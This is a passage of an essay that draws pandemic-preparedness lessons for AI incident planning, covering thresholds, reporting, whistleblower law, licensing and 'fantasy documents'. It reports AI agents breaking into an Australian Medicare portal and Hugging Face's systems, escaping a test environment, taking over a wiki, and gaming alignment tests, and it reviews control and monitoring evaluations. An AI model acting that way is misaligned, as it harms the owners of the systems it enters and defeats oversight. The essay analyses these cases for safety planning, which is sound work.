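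South Korea used the years after its MERS outbreak to add isolation beds and build a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan made similar preparations after SARS. Both found and isolated Covid-19 cases early. Jeremy Hunt, who was Britain's health secretary when officials discussed such measures in the 2016 exercises, told the inquiry that Britain might even have avoided the first lockdown if it had learned from other countries, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Preparation probably does not explain the whole difference between these countries and Britain, since Taiwan also restricted travel early.

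### A ranking that seemed to fail

The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second out of 195 countries. By mid-2022, each had recorded about 3,000 Covid-19 deaths per million people. The worldwide count was still below 900 per million in March 2024. *Sociopolitical Diagnostic Tools to Understand National and Local Response Capabilities and Vulnerabilities* calls the index a failure, and early studies seemed to agree. In 2020, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a weak positive correlation (0.31) between countries' scores and their deaths per million, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths.

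Later studies dispute this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at major European Union countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

Poor record-keeping explains part of the early result, because countries with weak health systems miss many deaths. They also tend to have younger populations, who are less likely to die of Covid-19. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for both, comparing countries with similar incomes 300 days after their first case. In the uncorrected data, a 10 per cent higher score was associated with about 3 per cent more deaths. After correcting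 for missing deaths, it was associated with 7 per cent fewer, and after correcting for age, 10 per cent fewer. The true value of the last figure could be anywhere from zero to about 20 per cent.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made similar corrections in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. According to the GHS Index website, they showed that the vast majority of well-prepared countries had lower death rates. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, but others have found the same pattern. On islands, however, a briefing from PHCC in New Zealand reports no meaningful relationship between scores and excess deaths, perhaps because an island can close its borders whatever its score.

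The index may partly measure wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. But each group is small and its scores vary less, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

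Preparation seems to have helped overall, but by less than its advocates hoped, and a high preparedness ranking did not guarantee a good response. Hallett suggests asking what a country is prepared for. Britain was prepared only to carry out its 2011 strategy, which the government abandoned almost as soon as Covid-19 arrived.

### Why successful preparation looks wasted

Successful preparation prevents the harm that would have shown it was necessary, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. Suppose a health agency responds to 20 alarms over several decades and stops two outbreaks that would have become pandemics. The public sees 20 expensive responses and no pandemics, just as it would have if every alarm had been false. People who judge the agency by this record will want to cut its budget, even though it prevented two pandemics.

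A mild disaster can mislead people in the same way. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was fairly mild for most people, and Britain never needed many of its stockpiles. Hallett thinks the experience gave governments a false sense of security, even though an official review warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff.

Officials can also use the paradox to excuse useless precautions, by claiming that a quiet year proves they worked. Defenders of the 1976 campaign cannot claim this, since the virus had apparently stopped spreading months before the first injection. To find out whether a precaution works, people have to compare places that took it with places that did not, or test it directly. They can also judge a decision by what was known at the time, if someone recorded the reasons and the estimated probability before the outcome was clear.

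### How preparation lapses

Before 1976, American officials mostly planned for a flu pandemic only after someone had found a new virus. Britain kept permanent plans, but the effort put into them still varied with events. After SARS in 2003, the virologist Philip Mortimer warned against quick fixes each time a threat appeared, because they would not build the laboratories and other infrastructure that a new disease would require. Ebola led England to commission four new two-bed treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases. In 2016 the health department stopped studying how East Asian countries managed quarantine, because it had other priorities.

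Hallett reports that from 2009 to January 2020, the government committed only about £3.8 million to research projects that scientists could design in advance and start as soon as a new disease appeared. The total cost of Covid-19 to the government is likely to exceed £376 billion. If every pandemic cost that much, the officials' estimate of a 3 per cent chance each year would imply an expected cost of about £11 billion a year. Even after Covid-19, the government's 2022 plan to make the country more resilient included no new money.

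Some of these cuts were reasonable. The Cabinet Office dealt with at least 32 emergencies after 2009 that forced it to change its priorities, and each was more urgent than a pandemic that might not come for decades. But there will always be something more urgent than a rare disaster, so preparation needs some staff and money that managers cannot move whenever another problem comes up.

### The Pandemic Agreement

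International preparation has been slow too. On 20 May 2025, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement. It cannot take effect until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

Countries have been negotiating the annex since July 2025. A seventh round of talks ended without a breakthrough in July 2026, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026). *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African countries want the duty to share pathogens and the right to share in the benefits to carry equal weight. They propose that countries or regions keep control of samples and data, and that manufacturers be required to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO to get access. Some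 negotiators think manufacturers could obtain the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate replied that countries will share quickly only if they can see what they get in return. In November 2026 the member states again promised to finish, this time by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

### General capacity and specific plans

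Several officials who had relied on the flu plan told the inquiry that they now preferred general capacity, such as laboratories, data systems and trained staff useful against many diseases. Narayanan and Kapoor want something similar for AI. But British officials had thought they already had such capacity, describing the flu strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They never rehearsed a pandemic of any other disease to test this.

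Specific scenarios are therefore still needed as tests. A company that believes it can handle any AI emergency could rehearse three different ones: an agent that copies itself to outside servers, a thief who steals a model, and a faulty update that disables software in hundreds of hospitals. If the emergency plan works only for the first, it is less general than the company believed. Hallett recommends that outside experts challenge the design of pandemic exercises. AI companies would benefit from the same practice, because people who write a plan tend to test it on the events they had in mind.

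Hallett also recommends a national exercise at least every three years, which would be far too slow for AI. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would grow about a thousandfold in that time. A company would do better to repeat its exercises before each major release and treat the old plan as expired until it has. Hallett wants governments to publish the lessons from each exercise within three months and an action plan within six. An AI company might have to keep some details secret, because a published weakness could help an attacker, but it could still tell a regulator which problems remain and who is responsible for fixing them.

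The 1976 campaign suggests separating preparations from actions that could hurt people. If a regulator receives a credible warning about a model that hospitals use, it can immediately tell them to get their manual procedures ready, and wait for more evidence before ordering them to switch the model off. Because software spreads much faster than a virus, the regulator would have to decide beforehand what evidence would justify that order. It should also settle beforehand who pays for the harm if the alarm is false. CDC tried to settle that question before the outbreak, but an official dismissed it, and the government had to negotiate with the vaccine manufacturers during the emergency.

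AI planners will find it harder to defend a permanent budget because they have no historical record like the one behind the British estimate of 3 per cent a year. They may also face a dispute like the one that has delayed the Pandemic Agreement. A company that reports a dangerous flaw in its own model may lose customers and attract investigators, while its competitors learn from the report. Companies therefore have a reason to report late or not at all unless they get something in return, such as prompt warnings about flaws that others have found.

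## Who should plan, and what a plan for advanced AI contains

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not learn of it until September. The breach did little damage, but the delay shows how easily a warning from a company's staff can fail to reach the people who need it.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, by making the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament describe what happened next.

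| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
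| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

The agent had retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that nobody believed it had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Albanese still criticised the company's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

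Most of the delay occurred at OpenAI, which found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, then took another four weeks to email the Australians. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. For nearly three months, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. One person at an AI company may write an agent's task, another may connect it to the internet, and a third may decide that an internal test does not need the usual safeguards. If a breach follows, each can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented it.

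Sharing a task can also make people less careful. Suppose one reviewer who feels fully responsible catches 80 per cent of dangerous faults and misses 20 per cent. The company replaces this person with five reviewers, who each catch only 30 per cent because they rely on one another. If their mistakes are independent, about 17 per cent of the faults will get past all five, so the company is hardly any safer than it was with one reviewer.

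A sensible way to divide the duty is to give each party the work only it can do. Engineers are the first to see a model's odd behaviour, so they should record it and make sure someone with authority knows. The company controls the budget, the agent's access and the release date, so it should write the plan and pay for it. A profession can define competent work across many companies and support members who refuse to do less. The state can hold competitors to the same rules and prepare the public services that an accident might affect. For example, OpenAI could not have repaired the Medicare portal, however good its plan was. The experts in the Delphi study likewise gave developers and governments the most responsibility.

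Each organisation also needs to name one person for every task and give that person the power to do it, because naming someone without that power only determines who will be blamed if the task isn't done.

### What an engineer can do without resigning

An engineer who thinks a release is unsafe can take two steps without permission, both of which leave a record. The first is to put the objection in writing, with the evidence and a description of the test result that would settle the matter. A manager can dismiss a general worry more easily than a request for a particular test. The second is to ask who would shut the system down in an emergency until someone is named.

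If that fails, the engineer can refuse to sign a safety statement that seems false and carry on with other work. Several engineers who object together are harder to ignore or punish than one. They can ask for the objection to go to the board so that it reaches the people in charge, unlike the engineers' doubts before the Challenger launch. After that, the choices are to drop the matter, leave, or tell someone outside.

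Resigning hurts safety as well as the engineer, because a person who leaves can no longer see what the company is doing. But staying is defensible only while the engineer's objections have some effect. An engineer who has objected to four releases and seen all four go ahead unchanged may be doing little except making the company look careful.

### Protection for whistleblowers

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not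 protect them because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

That gap remained two years later. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but private-sector workers are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. State laws are patchy, and most protect only people who report violations of the law. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. An engineer who had foreseen this and told the government might have had no protection.

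Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI companies' employees. Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, but covering contractors too, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both proposals were still before Congress in August.

Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has protected employees only if they warn of a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was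 eligible.

The catastrophic threshold suits early warnings poorly because a person who notices the first sign of a problem can seldom show that it could kill 50 people. The Medicare breach fell far short of that harm. The federal proposal is better here because it requires the employee to have reasonable grounds to believe there is a danger, but not to prove how large it is.

### Licensing AI engineers

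In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to train, prove their competence, and follow technical and ethical standards for their field. Careless work could lead to malpractice claims and the loss of their licence. Her main example is from 2020, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19 and predicting its spread, some in under four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools and judged none ready for patients, though some hospitals were already using them.

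Sharma thinks a profession would give engineers a loyalty beyond their employer. In an interview with Gosier (2026), *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, she said that engineers could then "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign" by pointing to professional standards. A self-governing association, like those in law and medicine, would set the standards, investigate complaints and protect its members.

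NSPE, the American engineering society, takes a similar position but limits it to AI systems with a direct impact on public safety. It wants the people who design, develop, deploy or oversee these systems to meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers. It also wants upgrades to receive as much care as the original launch, which is useful for products that change every few months.

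A licence certifies that its holder has learned an agreed body of knowledge, and no such body of knowledge exists for catastrophic risks from AI. An examiner can ask a structural engineer to calculate the load on a beam. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that models may do well on alignment tests because training taught them to game the tests. Licensing would therefore work best against known errors like those in the Covid-19 tools. An exam could still cover how to isolate an agent, keep usable logs and report an incident, all of which were relevant to the Medicare breach.

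Another difficulty is that if only American engineers needed licences, some of the work might move abroad or to Chinese rivals. Sharma herself doubts that the United States will slow down unless its competitors agree to do the same. But requiring licences need not slow development much. Because her proposal covers commercial products, a government could apply it to anything sold in its market, though it would have less effect on models that companies build for their own use.

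Established companies might also capture the system. The people best qualified to write the standards work for a few large laboratories and could, even unintentionally, write rules that only large laboratories can afford to follow. Sharma worries that industry will sway the government, but a professional association would face the same pressure if its committees included staff from the same companies. NSPE has an interest too, since many of its members already hold the kind of licence it recommends. Giving hospitals, insurers and other users seats on the committees would help, as would a rule that no company's employees can form a majority.

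A newer problem is that AI does part of the engineering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, cites a figure of 26 per cent for the share of AI development tasks that Anthropic's model Claude "leads". Licensing human engineers would not cover that work unless a licensed person had to check it and take responsibility for it.

These objections are stronger against licensing everyone than against licensing a few people. A law could require one licensed person to approve each major training run, internal use and release, much as a licensed engineer seals the drawings for a bridge. That would also reduce the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold anyone responsible. Such a law should wait until there is enough agreed knowledge to base a licensing exam on, and Sharma admits that her proposal is "not a quick fix".

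### Finding hazards and writing scenarios

A plan starts with a list of what could go wrong. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques that industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power use to find, analyse and evaluate risks. It strongly recommends starting from a taxonomy, an organised list of types of risk, so that planners can see which types they have forgotten. Planners can then reason forwards from a cause to its possible effects, or backwards from a harm to its possible causes.

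Scenario analysis works forwards from a starting situation. A team might imagine an agent with internet access and an instruction to find health data, then ask what it would do if a website blocked its access. The "fishbone" method, named after the shape of its diagram, works backwards from a bad result by repeatedly asking "why?" If a government learns of a breach only after three months, the team might find three separate faults that each need their own fix: nobody watched the agent's connections as it worked, nobody had a deadline for telling victims, and nobody knew whom to call.

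In a "bow tie" diagram, planners put a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They then add controls to prevent the event on the left and controls to limit the harm on the right. For an agent that breaks into someone else's system, the controls on the left might include a list of permitted websites, and those on the right an alarm, a way to disconnect the agent and a phone number for the victim. If the right side is empty, the company has no plan for what to do when prevention fails.

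Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend judging which risks matter most with the Delphi technique, which collects experts' forecasts, and a matrix that ranks each risk by its likelihood and consequences. When nobody can estimate an event's likelihood, the matrix can use the vulnerability of the threatened system instead. They think fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe could involve economic and political pressures as well as broken components. They do not expect the ten techniques they discuss to be enough, even together, and want companies to test models for dangerous abilities too.

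The timing of these assessments matters as much as the method. In a survey that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98 per cent of 51 experts agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94 per cent agreed that they should do so before training it. A company that assessed risks only before public release would have missed the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

### Thresholds and the person who decides

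A threshold is a result that the company has agreed in advance to act on. It is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR had extensive access to non-public data but could not be sure. When it is this unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, the plan should assume that it has, because otherwise the company can keep arguing about the result and use up the time that the early warning was meant to provide.

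Someone must also have the authority to act at once. Suppose that stopping an agent by mistake costs a company $50,000 in lost work, and that failing to stop a real break-in costs $20 million. The engineer on duty should stop the agent whenever the chance of a break-in is above $50,000 ÷ $20 million, or 1 in 400. At that level, 399 of every 400 stops would be false alarms. Few employees would dare to stop an agent on such weak evidence unless the company had promised in writing not to punish them for it. A vice-president who has to approve every stop will probably want much stronger evidence.

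### Preparing and rehearsing the response

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, treat a loss-of-control emergency as a problem of detection, escalation and containment in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). Escalation means getting the information to people who can act on it. Detection and escalation both went badly in the Medicare breach and in the attack on Hugging Face. In the Hugging Face case, according to sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI did not notice what its agent was doing until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

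Containment is much easier while the agent is still on the company's own machines. In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer considered three ways governments could respond to an AI that had already spread around the world: destroying electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, shutting down the internet, or releasing other software to hunt the AI down. The first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect, and none could be relied on to work. Planners should therefore put most of their effort into the first minutes and hours, when an engineer can still cut a network connection or cancel a password.

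Rehearsals should include routine steps. A company could send a test message to each agency it might need to warn and see how long a person takes to reply. OpenAI would have learned from such a test that Services Australia checked its tip-off inbox once a day. The agency would have learned that a warning from OpenAI would not go to its security centre, which worked around the clock.

### Reporting

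A company has to find an incident before it can report it, and preparing for an outside review can help. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some tests with internet access. The company discovered the gap while collecting records for an outside review by METR, and a fourth incident turned up. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

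OpenAI did worse with an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. If a company can decide for itself which incidents to report, outsiders can't tell whether a year without reports was a year without incidents. Plans need a fixed deadline for telling the victim, starting from the first credible sign of a breach, even if the full investigation isn't finished.

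### What the law and the White House accord require

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and respond to serious incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI planned to spend on computing every ten minutes in 2026. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the Medicare breach under that rule. Any report would have gone to California, not Australia.

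Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gave the European Commission the power to fine these developers from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains these duties in more detail. It lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, and it sets reporting deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

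Companies' own frameworks go further in places, but a company can rewrite its own rules. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, regardless of what its rivals did. Calvin also objected that a separate framework, which Anthropic wrote for legal compliance, contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, but a company is most likely to want it when a commitment starts to cost money. An outside body should have to agree before a company relaxes a threshold.

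In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines, which came in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The Medicare breach was unexpected access of this kind.

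The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Cotra also thinks that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could show to be true or false. Auditors can still check simpler things, such as whether the emergency telephone number works.

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would license models instead of engineers. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

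Voluntary documents may also acquire legal force through the courts. In 2022, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting its guidance on AI risk, the think tank FAI urged it to cover rare catastrophes. *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (FAI, 2022) also noted that courts and insurers might expect companies to follow the guidance as part of due care. A company that ignores it may then have trouble persuading a judge that it met the standard of care.

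### METR's test of a risk report

The best public evidence about the quality of such documents comes from Anthropic, which lets outsiders criticise it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's case as a series of claims. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely" in its models, but thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The report also lists ways the company could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

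Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

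The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This matters for planning because a safety case that depends on a model's limited abilities gets weaker with every new model, whereas one based on good safeguards might last. If Anthropic's methods cannot detect a higher risk, its next report could repeat the reassuring conclusion when it is no longer true.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but the criticism is public only because Anthropic allowed it. An auditor under the White House accord would need the right to publish without the company's permission.

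### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people but don't work. Organisations write them when the public demands protection from something that nobody knows how to control. Many of the people who write these plans believe in them, but the plans mainly serve to persuade regulators and the public that experts have the danger under control.

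One of Clarke's cases is the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Alaska. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the barge meant to carry the clean-up equipment was out of service, and crews never recovered most of the oil. Working equipment would have been of limited help, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill that large in open water. Another is the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. The local government decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in evacuation planning, so the electricity company wrote a plan in which its own employees would direct traffic. The plant never went into commercial operation.

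Clarke's argument also applies to AI, because a plan for a superintelligent system that is working against its makers would rest on even less experience than the plan for the oil spill. A company that publishes such a plan may win permission to build something it would otherwise not have been allowed to build. In an honest plan, the company would admit that it has no response to some scenarios, and a regulator should treat that admission as a reason to forbid whatever could cause them.

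An untested plan is a fantasy if it is written so that nobody could find out that it doesn't work. Being untested isn't enough to make it one, since every plan is untested at first. The wording often shows the difference, as in these invented examples.

| Part of the plan | Wording that only reassures | Wording that someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | "We consider a wide range of risks" | Each hazard has a named owner and a date for its next review |
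| Thresholds | "We will act if risks become unacceptable" | If an agent enters an outside system without permission, all similar runs stop |
| Decisions | "Senior leaders will be consulted" | The engineer on duty may stop any agent without asking |
| Response | "We will take appropriate measures" | Staff can disconnect every agent within ten minutes |
| Rehearsal | "We regularly test our procedures" | The last drill failed at two points, and one is still not fixed |
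| Reporting | "We will promptly notify those affected" | Staff telephone the victim within 24 hours and keep trying until someone answers |

A precisely worded plan can still be a fantasy if nobody has bought the equipment or trained the staff. An inspector can test for this by picking one step in the plan and asking to see it done that afternoon. The inspector can also ask when the plan last led the company to do something expensive, such as delaying a release or cancelling a test. A young company may have no example yet, but one that has released many powerful models and never changed a decision because of its plan probably wrote the plan for show.
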